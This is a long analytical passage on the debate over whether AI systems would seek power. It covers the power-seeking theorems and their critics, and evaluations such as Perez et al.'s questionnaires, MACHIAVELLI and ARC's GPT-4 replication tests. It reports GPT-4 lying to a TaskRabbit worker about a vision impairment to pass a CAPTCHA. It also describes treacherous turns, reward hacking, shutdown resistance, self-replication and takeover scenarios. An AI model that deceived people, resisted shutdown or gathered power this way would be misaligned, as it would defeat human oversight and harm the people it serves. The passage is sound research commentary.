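Turner withdrew the application of the theorems but not the proofs. He says he is proud of *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* and considers it well written within its scope, but that it treats reward as the agent's goal "super strongly". He prefers *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, which makes this mistake less and has some chance of applying to realistic agents. He is harsher about both papers in a footnote to the memo, where he calls himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments" because he wrote two papers on them.

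In his note to Ngo, Turner wrote that the theorems do have interesting implications for agents with internal utility functions. An AI that compared plans by how many diamonds it expected each to produce would be such an agent. The number of diamonds would then be its actual goal, not just a number that someone used to train it. The theorems can't show that training will produce an AI that works this way.

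Turner also limited the memo to models that learn mainly by imitating text and then get light training on human feedback. He set aside systems that people deliberately train to act autonomously. When a commenter asked about long training on tasks where only the outcome earns a reward, Turner replied that this "could be a very bad idea", though it wasn't obvious to him that it led to disaster by default. Companies now sell agents for long tasks, so the memo leaves out some of the systems that people worry about most.

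### From staying on to taking over

Other critics accept that the proofs are correct but question what they add to the argument for catastrophe. Thorstad (2024) made five objections in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, and his revised paper of June 2026 focuses on three.

Thorstad argues that the theorems are mainly about shutdown, whereas the argument for catastrophe needs AI systems that would permanently disempower humanity. A machine might resist being turned off without seeking any further control over people. He thinks resistance to shutdown matters mostly later in the argument, as a reply to people who say we could just switch off a machine that was trying to take over.

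Turner and his co-authors had tried to fill this gap by conjecturing that very patient agents tend to gather resources at others' expense. Thorstad replies that wanting to keep options open doesn't mean wanting as many as possible. Disempowering people might even remove some options, because it would leave the machine with fewer agents to deal with. And power in Turner's sense only means being in a good position to reach one's goals, so an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

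None of Turner's theorems shows that resisting shutdown leads to disempowering humanity, so Thorstad's objection stands. But resistance to shutdown would be a serious problem even without a takeover, because LeCun and others expect people to correct AI systems after something goes wrong.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares do have a theorem about taking resources. Thorstad finds it unsurprising, because their agent cares little or nothing about the region where people live. He compares this to how little he cares for coffee beans, which he grinds up every morning. How much the agent cares about that region is an input to the model, and designers could presumably set it high. They could also have the agent multiply the value of each plan by the probability that people would judge it not to be catastrophic. A plan worth 100 with a 10% chance of passing that test would then count as 10 and lose to a plan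 worth 60 with a 99% chance, which would count as 59.4.

These repairs are easy to make in a theoretical model, but Turner's point about reward makes them look harder in practice. Engineers adjust a network's parameters until it behaves well, rather than entering a value for human life directly, and then have to find out what goals it has learned.

### Dreamland

In his best-known objection, Thorstad applies the theorems' method to a different world. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can move between freely but never leave. The agent does only harmless things there, such as counting sheep.

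If Dreamland is large enough, the theorems imply that most reward functions make going there optimal. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in one of eight dream states or one of two rooms outside. If all ten states have different rewards, the highest is in Dreamland in 80% of the ways to assign those rewards to the states. If a single shutdown state replaced the eight dream states, the agent would settle in one of the two rooms in two-thirds of the possible assignments.

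Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner with two bad choices. If agents would tend to go to Dreamland, engineers could solve the problem by building a Dreamland. If a clever agent would see that all the dream states are much the same, then what matters is how it values them, and counting them proves little.

The natural reply is to count only the differences that an agent's goal could plausibly be about. An agent that wants diamonds will value all eight dream states equally, because none of them contains any diamonds. Turner had made a similar adjustment in a post he wrote before his reassessment. In one small example, an agent that goes left can finish on either of two squares, both with triangles. If it goes right, it can finish on any of three squares, each with a circle or a star. Turner's theorems guarantee only that at least half of reward arrangements favour going right when every square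 can have its own reward, but the guarantee rises to at least two-thirds when reward depends only on the shape.

This is a good answer to Dreamland, but it concedes the main point, which is that the count depends on what the agent's goal can distinguish. The count can't be interpreted until someone says which goals are likely. Turner acknowledges in his post that the result fails for some sets of goals. For example, if designers could give a StarCraft agent only goals that penalise holding resources, it would learn to throw its resources away, even if it lost as a result.

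### The values an agent might have had

Thorstad also argues that we can't predict how an actual agent will act by rearranging its values, because an agent acts on the values it has. If it values shutdown most, it will shut down, even if most rearrangements of its values would have led it to stay on.

A defender of the theorems could say the rearrangements represent other agents that designers might easily have built. Thorstad replies with a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements that favour a crime, without making him any more likely to commit one. He thinks a superintelligent machine with a reasonable capacity for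 moral learning would be in a similar position.

The best reply to Thorstad comes from Krakovna and Kramar's result, since training may give a machine no guidance in a wholly new situation, whereas his upbringing gave him plenty of guidance about robbing old ladies. But their result also assumes that every goal compatible with training is equally likely, which he disputes. His example assumes that a machine's moral learning would carry over to new situations as well as his own has. So he has shown that the count can't be read as a probability, but not that the real probability is low.

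### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tests instrumental convergence without reward functions or Markov decision processes. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with random desires about complete ways the world could be. Sia picks the action with the highest expected utility.

If Sia has only two actions to choose from, its desires are as likely to favour one as the other. Let P_A(*w*) and P_B(*w*) be the probabilities of world *w* after actions A and B, and let D(*w*) be how much Sia likes that world. Then A is better than B by

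Σ [P_A(*w*) − P_B(*w*)] × D(*w*)

Gallow assumes that the values of D are independent and equally likely to fall above or below the same average, so the sum is as likely to be negative as positive. If Sia could accept or refuse a fortune, half of its possible desires would favour refusing, because nothing in the set-up makes Sia more likely to want the things that money buys.

Some biases do appear in more complicated choices. Sia tends to prefer actions that leave less to chance. Suppose one action is sure to lead to one world, two others are each a fair coin flip between two further worlds, and Sia's desires follow a normal distribution. Averaging two worlds makes extreme results less common, so the first action is best about 37% of the time, compared with 32% for each coin flip. Gallow also finds biases towards keeping one's present desires and towards having more choices later. He finds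 none for the other items on Bostrom's list, such as resource acquisition, and concludes that the biases support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe weakly at best.

The biases Gallow does find may conflict with each other. In an online discussion of a draft, he noted that an early move that opens up more choices is part of more possible plans, which counts in its favour, but that those plans are worse in one respect because they leave more to chance. He had "no idea" which effect would be stronger in a particular case. The bias towards keeping one's desires is also in dispute. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

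Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that Gallow's results assume total ignorance of an AI's goals. People always know something about the goals of a machine they have built. Companies train AI systems to write software, earn money and answer questions, and most of those tasks go better with more computers and worse if someone turns the system off. Unlike Sia, a commercial AI is probably more likely to value wealth than poverty. Power-seeking could therefore be more likely than Gallow's results suggest, or less likely if training also gives the system a reason to respect limits.

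Turner's own work supports this reading. He found that instrumental convergence disappears if goals can assign any value to any complete record of what the agent does and sees. In that case, as many goals favour dying as surviving. Instrumental convergence returns when goals depend only on what the agent observes or on the state of the world, as a goal about diamonds would. Omohundro and Bostrom assumed goals of this kind in their examples, but neither Turner's theorems nor Gallow's show how often training will produce them.

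## Power-seeking as something to measure in language models, 2021–2023

Ngo, whose objections Turner eventually accepted, tried to restate the case for risk in terms of the networks that companies train. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), Ngo, Chan and Mindermann complained that most earlier writers had relied on abstract concepts from classical AI, and that those who discussed deep learning had done so very informally.

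Ngo and colleagues imagine a very capable future system that developers train in two stages. The system first learns to predict huge quantities of text and perhaps other data. Developers then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate the system's outputs and training makes it more likely to produce the kind they rate highly. Chatbot developers were already using RLHF.

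### The argument for trained networks

RLHF rewards whatever looks good to people, so a system can earn reward by exploiting their mistakes. The robot hand in Carlsmith's report did this by only seeming to grasp an object. Ngo and colleagues expect such cheating to get harder to catch as systems gain situational awareness, meaning knowledge of themselves and their circumstances that they can use when choosing what to do. A system that knew which errors its supervisors check for could avoid those errors and cheat in other ways.

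The system also learns goals. Ngo and colleagues say a network has a goal if it consistently chooses its behaviour by predicting whether that behaviour will lead to certain outcomes. The goal may not be the one its makers intended. In one experiment they cite, an agent earned rewards for opening boxes and needed a key for each box. Boxes outnumbered keys in training, so collecting every key was useful. When researchers supplied more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it couldn't use.

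A system may apply a goal in situations very different from those it was trained on. OpenAI trained a language model to follow instructions in English, and it also followed instructions in French. Ngo and colleagues think a more advanced system might pursue a goal through much longer tasks and more ambitious methods than those in its training. This fills a gap in the coffee-robot example, because a system that pursues a goal over years has many uses for power.

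They suggest guessing which goals a system will learn by looking for whatever most consistently accompanies reward. If supervisors often reward false claims because they believe them, the system may learn the goal of being convincing. Many tasks also require resources, so training might reinforce acquiring them as a goal in itself, much as evolution gave people a wish for social approval. That would be power-seeking without instrumental convergence, because the system would want resources for their own sake. Someone watching it gather money couldn't tell whether it wanted the money as an end or as a means to something else.

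The last step is mostly Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. A system with situational awareness would also recognize that scoring well in training helps it, because people would then trust it and deploy more copies, and training would not change its goals. It would behave well until it no longer needed to, as in the treacherous turn. Training would keep reinforcing the bad goal, because that goal was producing the good behaviour.

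The later steps of the argument have less evidence behind them. Many trained agents had exploited flaws in their rewards. The examples of learned goals were mostly small, and Ngo and colleagues call it an open question how far single networks trained without an explicit planning component plan towards goals at all. Their argument requires only that such planning become much more common. For power-seeking itself, they rely on Bostrom's argument and Turner's theorems, although Ngo had told Turner that studying optimal policies was a mistake.

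A later revision of the paper adds evidence about situational awareness. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, correctly answered 85% of a set of questions about things like its own architecture and training, where earlier tests had been inconclusive. On power-seeking, the revision adds two experiments published after the paper's first version, one by Perez and colleagues and one by Pan and colleagues. Ngo and colleagues admit that many of their concepts are still abstract and informal, and they ask others to test the hypotheses.

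### Stated wishes

Perez and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, published *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* in December 2022. Writing good test questions by hand is slow, so they had language models write 154 sets of them, on subjects from political views to the desire for power. Each question came with a label for the answer that would show the behaviour being tested. Crowdworkers who checked samples agreed with 90 to 100% of the labels.

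A typical question in the sets about advanced AI describes an offer, such as more influence, or a threat, such as a shutdown, and lists possible answers. The score is how strongly the model favours the answer that shows the behaviour. Perez and colleagues compared models of up to 52 billion parameters with different amounts of RLHF training. Larger models more strongly favoured answers that expressed a desire to acquire resources and preserve their goals. Models with more RLHF training more strongly favoured answers that expressed a desire to avoid being shut down, even though developers used RLHF to make models safer.

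The trends were a discovery about what models say, and nobody had set out to train models to give these answers. But the questions measure whether a model says it wants power, which is different from the instrumental claim that it would seek power as a means to other goals. Most of the questions give the model no other goal that power would serve, so a model that valued power for its own sake would score as high as one that valued it as a means. The model can also answer without having to give anything up, find a way to get the power or risk being caught.

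Other explanations don't require the model to want anything. Language models learn from text that includes many stories about machines that don't want to die, and a larger model may simply be better at continuing them. RLHF might also train the model to speak as a keen assistant that would rather keep running so it can help people. This is a kind of instrumental reasoning, but the model could repeat it without ever acting on it.

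Researchers still measure power-seeking by scoring what models say. *Cortex* (2026), a paper on storing information in a model's parameters, uses a second model to score each response from 1 to 4 on whether it expresses a wish for more power or recognises that influence over people is worth having. Recognising that power is valuable is quite different from wanting more of it. Omohundro, Bostrom and Carlsmith all acknowledge that power is valuable to almost any agent, and they wrote to warn people about it.

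### Influence in text games

In April 2023, Pan and colleagues published MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that records how language models and other agents act in 134 story-based text games. The games contain more than half a million scenes, most of them about dealings between people. In each scene, the agent reads a passage and picks an action from a menu. It earns points for reaching the game's goals. A language model labelled the scenes for harm, deception and gains in power, among other things, because there were far too many for people to label.

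The benchmark treats power as the ability to influence the state of the world. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), which uses the benchmark to test a way of steering agents as they choose actions, gives the score as

Power = (1/*k*) × Σ (*E*_energy + *E*_money + *E*_well-being + *E*_influence)

Each *E* adds up one kind of power over the scenes of a single play-through. Energy means physical energy, well-being means the agent's effect on how other characters fare, and influence means the agent's effect on anyone's social standing. The power score is averaged over *k* play-throughs, so an agent that scored 6 in one and 10 in another would have a power score of 8. The benchmark counts ethical violations and harm to others separately.

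The survey *AI Deception* (2023) reports that agents trained purely to earn points did best at the games but behaved worst. Ngo and colleagues note that these agents also took the most power-seeking actions. The survey describes a sharp trade-off between ethical behaviour and success for GPT-4 as well. Pan and colleagues, describing their own results, wrote more mildly of "some tension" between reward and ethics. They also found that they could steer agents towards less harmful choices while keeping them competent.

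This is closer to the instrumental claim than a questionnaire is, because the agent acts and has a goal other than power. But the games' writers decided what power could be used for. If ambitious characters tend to prosper in these stories, training an agent to score points will directly reinforce ambitious choices, and the agent can learn that seizing the throne usually earns points without working out why. An agent that has learned from other text how such stories go may make the same choices.

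The score also mixes things that people would want to keep apart. For example, it counts a large effect on others' well-being as power, even when the effect comes from a doctor curing a village. Adding energy to money and social standing requires a partly arbitrary exchange rate between them. Turner's measure, an average over many goals, doesn't have this problem, but nobody could calculate it for half a million scenes of fiction.

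### GPT-4 and the ability to gain resources

A month before MACHIAVELLI appeared, OpenAI released GPT-4 with a system card, a document about the model's risks in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Its section on risky behaviours that might emerge in more powerful models gives the instrumental argument as a reason for testing. OpenAI wrote that "power-seeking is optimal for most reward functions and many types of agents", which is the popular version of Turner's theorems, without the symmetries or the other conditions.

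OpenAI had given early access to GPT-4 to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano had founded. ARC tested whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without help. It put GPT-4 in a simple program that let the model run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, given a cloud server, a little money and an account with a language model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included launching a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding its traces on the server it was already using.

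ARC found the model ineffective at this. The result was preliminary because ARC tested early versions, couldn't fine-tune them and had no access to the version OpenAI released. OpenAI accepted that ARC would have to fine-tune and test the released model before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

In an episode that became famous, the model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, and asked for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. ARC had told the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should hide the truth and invent an excuse. It told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

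The lie was a means to another end, so it is the closest example in any of these tests to the reasoning Omohundro described. But the researchers had set the task, and solving a CAPTCHA gives a model little power. ARC Evals, the team that ran the tests, later said the exchange had received more attention than it expected.

Beth Barnes, who led the team, said it studied models' ability to gain resources and evade human oversight. She reported that models had some success with parts of the task, such as browsing the internet, getting people to do things for them and making long-term plans, but couldn't carry out the whole task reliably. When she discussed the work in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, the interviewer from *Asterisk* said that the team focused on models that "might try to seize power on their own". The tests were about models' ability, which is easy to confuse with whether they would try.

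In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) designed a more rigorous test of the ability, which they called "autonomous replication and adaptation". They built four agents from GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and tested them on 12 tasks. According to *Evaluating Large Language Models* (2023), a survey of such tests, the tasks ranged from finding a password in a file system to modifying a language model so that it could handle longer texts. The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

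The failures were often clumsy. The phishing task targeted a student volunteer, and the team allowed no emails to be sent. A GPT-4 agent researched someone else with the same name, made an unconvincing login page, and then got stuck clicking on the wrong part of a web host's site.

ARC Evals chose the 12 tasks so that an agent unable to do almost all of them probably couldn't replicate on its own, but completing all 12 would not have proved that an agent could. The team found that the released GPT-4 completed three more tasks than the early version. OpenAI had fine-tuned the released version to be more helpful and less harmful, so ordinary product work had unintentionally improved a dangerous ability. A commenter suggested giving the same tasks to human programmers, which would have made the scores easier to interpret.

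Companies have long since replaced the models that produced these results. Even in 2024, OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* reported that GPT-4o had failed at replication in all 100 trials, although it completed some of the steps. The low scores were good evidence that those models couldn't take over anything, but they aren't evidence about later ones.

### What the tests leave open

| Test | What researchers recorded | Notion of power | What it leaves open |
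|---|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues, 2022 | Answers to questions about power, resources and shutdown | A stated wish | Whether the model would act on it, and whether it wants power as a means |
| MACHIAVELLI, 2023 | Choices in text games | Influence inside a story | Whether the agent works out that power is useful or has learned that it earns points |
| ARC's tests of GPT-4, 2023 | Completion of assigned tasks | The ability to acquire resources | Whether the model would do any of this unasked |

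ARC's tests help show whether a system could gain power if it tried, and the argument for catastrophe depends partly on that ability. The tests weren't meant to show that a system would try. A model could pass all of them and still do only what its users asked, and a model with a strong tendency to seek power could be too incompetent to pass any.

A direct test of the instrumental claim would give a model an ordinary goal and the chance to acquire something it hadn't been told to acquire, such as extra computer access. Researchers would then vary whether the access helped with the goal. If the model took it in 40% of runs when it was useful and 5% when it was useless, it would appear to be seeking power as a means. If the figures were 40% and 38%, the model would probably have a habit of taking access, which may be just as dangerous but has a different cause. None of the three projects made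 this comparison, though experiments from 2024 onwards came closer to it.

### Whether the answers predict behaviour

Most of the later research suggests that models' stated wishes predict very little about what the models do. If they predicted behavior well, they would still be useful, since asking questions takes much less work than building realistic tests.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured the behaviour of 12 models in nine existing evaluations and asked the models to predict it. One evaluation recorded, for each of many academic subjects, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. This tested whether a model could predict the subjects in which it would give in more often. Perfect predictions would have a correlation of 1 with the measured rates, and useless ones a correlation of about 0.

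| What the prediction used | Average correlation with behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's account of itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's account of itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's account of "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the same questions | 0.28 |
| The measured behaviour of other models, without asking this one | 0.53 |

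The models' estimates were informed by how AI assistants behave in general, and asking a model about itself mainly added a flattering bias. When a high rate meant harmful behaviour, models that had seen only a description gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. Blandfort and Pawar found no sign that the frontier models in the study were better at this than the smaller ones.

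The study was not specifically about power-seeking, and its closest evaluation used scenarios in which a model could resort to blackmail or leak secrets. The correlation for that evaluation was 0.19, the highest of the nine but still weak. Some of the safest models behaved almost identically in every condition, which left little variation to predict, and they may have recognised that they were being tested.

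The bias affects how to interpret answers to Perez and colleagues' questions today. In 2022 the worry was that a model's stated desire for power might not be real. A developer can now train a model to deny any such desire, and the denial would be no more informative than the earlier statement. Blandfort and Pawar warn against being reassured by a model's statement that it would not do something.

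The questions may have been at fault, because many researchers had borrowed them from human personality tests. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, wrote 300 questionnaire items about things language models do, such as refusing too readily or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. He gave them to 25 models, 30 times each, and had 151 people rate samples of the models' behaviour. The average correlation between the questionnaire and the ratings was 0.09, though it was somewhat higher for wordiness, at 0.40. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also compared 25 models, using scenarios written to match each questionnaire statement closely, and self-reports still predicted behaviour poorly.

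A model's answers can be consistent with one another and still fail this test. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), researchers asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes and used the choices to rank the outcomes for each model. The rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices that weren't used to make them, which shows a stable pattern of answers, but the paper's subtitle reports a gap between these preferences and what the models did.

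Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that other studies have found that stated preferences do predict behaviour in particular settings. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) examines when this happens by comparing specific intentions with broad traits, and answers from the same session with answers from a separate one. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes earlier work in which a model's stated intentions matched its behaviour only when the task was specific, both came from one session and the model could control the behaviour. It also reports that the directions inside a network that shift self-reports are nearly independent of those that shift behaviour, so changing one can leave the other unchanged. Perez and colleagues asked about general wishes, with no task to follow, and questions of that kind are the least likely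 to meet the conditions for a match.

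## Why Hinton and Bengio took up the argument in 2023

In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google to speak about the dangers of AI. He and Yoshua Bengio had done much of the research behind systems like GPT-4, and both now warned that machines might take control from people. Hinton told The New Yorker that he was "a kind of latecomer to worrying about the risks".

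### What they had said before

In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews, Ford (2018) asked Hinton and Bengio about superintelligent machines. Bengio said he wasn't worried, because the scenarios didn't fit the way people built AI, and called them "science fiction as far as I'm concerned". He thought they might distract people from the dangers of killer robots and targeted political advertising.

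Hinton thought nuclear war and an engineered virus were much bigger threats to humanity's existence than AI. He expected it would probably be 10 to 100 years before a machine could hold a two-hour conversation as well as a person.

Bengio had become somewhat more receptive to the argument by October 2019, when he moderated the Facebook debate between LeCun and Russell. He said it wasn't clear that people could handle machines with slightly wrong objectives, though it seemed reasonable to think people would learn to. He added that such machines were "not for tomorrow".

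Bengio also doubted one of LeCun's remedies, having equally powerful AI systems set the objectives of the dangerous ones. LeCun compared this to a method in which one network produces images while a second, acting as a judge, learns to tell them from real ones. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, Bengio replied that such judges tend to be biased. If the judge stops learning, the first network ends up producing the same thing over and over. Bengio therefore already knew the instrumental argument, but he saw the problem as a subject for research rather than an emergency.

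### Hinton's subgoal

In a PBS NewsHour interview published on 5 May 2023, Geoff Bennett asked Hinton why an AI would want to manipulate people, and whether it would have to be sentient. Hinton set sentience aside. He said that someone who wants to get to the airport forms the subgoal of finding a taxi. He argued that an AI that can form subgoals will soon notice that one of them, to "get more control, get more power", helps with all the goals people give it.

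Hinton expected the AI to be good at manipulating people because it would have read Machiavelli and every novel ever written. It might get them to give it more power without their realising. He compared them to a two-year-old who is asked whether he wants peas or cauliflower and doesn't realise he needn't have either. That November, Rothman quoted a shorter version of Hinton's argument in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, in which getting more control is "a very general subgoal that helps with almost all goals".

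Hinton's argument is a simple version of Omohundro's and Bostrom's, but Bostrom compares machines that have different goals, while Hinton describes one machine that receives many goals from people. Suppose an assistant books flights today and will get an unknown task tomorrow. Money and extra computers would help with most of the tasks it might get, so it has a reason to collect them now. This reasoning is close to Turner's measure of power, which averages over many goals.

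But the assistant has this reason only if it already cares about tomorrow's task. Otherwise it has as little use for power as a robot that only has to fetch one cup of coffee. Hinton's example shows why a machine would form subgoals, but not why it would seek as much power as he feared.

He was surer about what would happen if it did. Toronto Life's *Rage Against the Machine* quotes him as seeing no chance of people staying in control of such machines "if they want control". He and LeCun disagree mostly about whether the machines would want it.

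### Bengio's routes to a rogue AI

Bengio set out a more formal case in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, a May 2023 essay on which Hinton gave feedback. He defines a potentially rogue AI as an autonomous system whose behavior could catastrophically harm a large fraction of humanity. His first hypothesis is that human-level intelligence is possible in a machine, because brains are biological machines. His second is that a computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because it could copy itself, combine what the copies learned, and read far faster.

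Bengio concludes that someone could build a superintelligent AI that sets and pursues its own goals. Such an AI would be potentially rogue unless its goals guaranteed that it would avoid harming humanity. This is true almost by definition, since "potentially rogue" means only that the system *could* do great harm. Bengio acknowledges that it might not do that harm, but he argues that nobody yet knows how to align this kind of system well enough, and that a large difference in power could turn a slight misalignment into a serious one.

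The second hypothesis also applies to AI systems used for defence. By the time anyone could build a rogue AI, people might have other systems of similar ability, with the same advantages in copying and learning. Bengio mainly compares the rogue AI with people who have no such help.

The essay describes several ways a rogue AI could arise, and only some of them need instrumental goals.

| Route | How it leads to harm | Does it need instrumental goals? |
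|---|---|---|
| Malicious people | Someone gives a powerful AI the goal of destroying humanity | No, because the harm is the goal |
| Unintended subgoals | An AI turns most of the planet into computers so that it can do its task better | Yes |
| Wireheading | An AI learns to cheat so that it always gets its reward, and then does anything to keep the reward coming | Yes, because cheating alone might hurt nobody, but the AI has a reason to stop people from interfering |
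| Humanlike design | Researchers build machines with a survival instinct | No, because the machine wants to survive for its own sake |
| Competition | Companies and armies keep choosing the more powerful and autonomous systems, which are better at deceiving people | Not necessarily, because selection can favour this behaviour even if no system works out that it is useful |

Bengio considers a malicious person the simplest route to dangerous AI, and thinks this risk alone justifies a massive investment in policy and research. A reader could therefore reject instrumental convergence and still accept much of his argument. Bengio also argues that machines could acquire a survival instinct through design or competition, which qualifies LeCun and Zador's reassurance that they never evolved one.

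In another of Bengio's examples, someone asks an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of humanity, because people are the main obstacle. This involves instrumental reasoning, since the killing is a means to the goal, but little power-seeking, since the AI doesn't need lasting control over anyone.

### What had changed

In August 2023, Bengio explained his change of mind in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He had read a draft of Russell's *Human Compatible* and understood the argument "intellectually", but thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away. When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its mistakes and found some. Within a month or two, he was more impressed by how well it used language, and GPT-4 then seemed better at reasoning.

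Bengio inferred that most of the improvement had come from more computing power, longer training and better data, because the underlying design had probably not changed much. He had also spent two years on a method he hoped would supply some of the missing reasoning ability. He now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

Hinton's estimate had changed too. In May 2023 he said he used to think machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away. Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying "I have suddenly switched my views", referring to whether AI would become more intelligent than people.

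Hinton's main reason was the way digital systems share what they learn. He compared them to 10,000 people who all know something as soon as one of them learns it (Fortune, 2023). In 2018 he had told Martin Ford that one person can't give another the connection strengths in their brain, and that these would be useless in a different brain anyway. Identical copies of a neural network can share their connection strengths directly.

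Computers can transfer information far faster than people can speak it. Bengio puts human speech at 39 bits per second. At that rate, dictating a trillion connection strengths of 16 bits each would take about 13,000 years. A link that carries 100 billion bits per second could copy them in less than three minutes.

Hinton also told Bennett that the new systems had about a trillion connections, compared with 100 trillion in a brain, but could learn much more than any one person knows. He thought this suggested they had a better learning algorithm than the brain. The comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the systems had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

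All these reasons concern how capable AI will be and how soon, not whether a capable machine would seek power. The argument that it would was not new. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a 2015 New Yorker profile of Bostrom, had already explained it to general readers, using the example of a machine whose only goal is to win a game.

Hinton and Bengio's expertise is most relevant to how fast neural networks are improving, so their surprise at the pace deserves some weight. Their change of mind is not new evidence for instrumental convergence. But the timing matters to anyone who already accepts the instrumental argument, because a danger expected in ten years calls for more work now than one expected in two hundred.

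### One sentence and a full argument

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement calling for reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" to be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. *Taking control*, a set of policy proposals from the same year, reproduces the statement in full. The newsletter Obsolete describes Hinton and Bengio as the lead signatories, followed by the heads of OpenAI and other leading AI companies.

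The statement doesn't explain how AI might cause extinction. Someone who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus could sign it, and so could someone who feared a machine that resisted shutdown. This probably made signatures easier to collect, but it also makes a signature poor evidence that the signer accepted the power-seeking argument.

*Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) did describe a mechanism. The paper appeared in *Science* in May 2024, and its 25 authors include Russell. For much the same reasons as Carlsmith, it warns that even careful developers may produce systems with unintended goals. Such systems could gain people's trust, acquire money, influence decision-makers and copy themselves across servers, all "as a means to an end".

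In support, the paper cites Turner's theorems, the questionnaires by Perez and colleagues, the MACHIAVELLI games and "The Off-Switch Game". None of these showed a real system acquiring resources to serve some other goal, and a year before the paper appeared in *Science*, Turner had publicly withdrawn his claim that the theorems mattered for alignment. However, Bengio and colleagues are suitably cautious, writing that future systems *could* behave this way and admitting that researchers don't agree on how extreme risks would arise.

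They also describe how people could lose control without any AI seeking power, as in Christiano's first story. AI systems "will not need to plot for influence if it is freely handed over". Companies, governments and armies may feel forced to replace people with AI and stop checking its decisions, because rivals that do so will be faster and cheaper.

The paper recommends that large technology companies and public funders spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Hinton had told Bennett that spending on keeping AI under control should roughly equal spending on making it more powerful.

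### Colleagues who were not persuaded

Some critics thought that warnings about a takeover distracted people from misinformation, fraud and discrimination. Their complaint was about priorities and did not address whether the argument was right. Bengio had made a similar complaint in 2018. When Bennett raised it with Hinton, Hinton agreed that the other problems were important. He said he had added the threat of a machine takeover partly because countries might cooperate on it, since it would threaten all of them.

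Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, wrote in his newsletter in 2023 that he found the arguments about AI causing human extinction vague, and that they amounted to saying it could happen. He said he could no more prove that it wouldn't than prove that radio signals from Earth wouldn't lead aliens to destroy humanity. This is a fair objection to Bengio's formal claims, which are about what could happen.

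Bengio's August essay draws on a 1939 disagreement between two physicists. Enrico Fermi thought there was perhaps a 10% chance that a nuclear chain reaction would work, and that the conservative course was to play down the possibility. His colleague Leo Szilard thought the conservative course was to assume it would work and take precautions. Bengio sides with Szilard on how to act. But taking precautions requires some reason to think the danger is more likely than an alien invasion, which the instrumental argument is meant to provide.

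In 2019, LeCun, who would oppose Bengio at the Munk Debate in June 2023, told him that until someone had the beginnings of a design for an intelligent autonomous machine, they were "arguing about the sex of angels". Bengio thought chatbots had weakened this objection. He pointed to AutoGPT, a program that turned a language model into an agent that could pursue goals on the internet. AutoGPT was unreliable, so it was better evidence that people would try to build agents than that the agents would be capable.

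### Machines without goals and machines that care

In his May 2023 essay, Bengio wrote that the safest AI he could imagine was one with "no agency at all", only a scientific understanding of the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), written with colleagues, develops this into a proposal called Scientist AI. One part of the system would generate theories to explain what it observed, and another would use them to answer questions. Both would account for their uncertainty. The system would make predictions without having any goal. In June 2025 Bengio launched a non-profit, LawZero, to work on it, and he was still recommending this kind of AI in Delhi in 2026.

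Scientist AI could also act as a check on other systems. Before an AI agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause serious harm, and a safeguard would block the action if the estimate exceeded a set limit, such as 1 in 1,000.

Bostrom had raised a problem with this kind of plan in the 2015 profile. A machine that only answers questions might still have "agent-like processes" inside it. If someone asked it whether a DeLorean could be turned into a time machine, it might arrange for the police to impound one so that it could run a test. The example assumes that the machine can act in the world, which developers could try to prevent.

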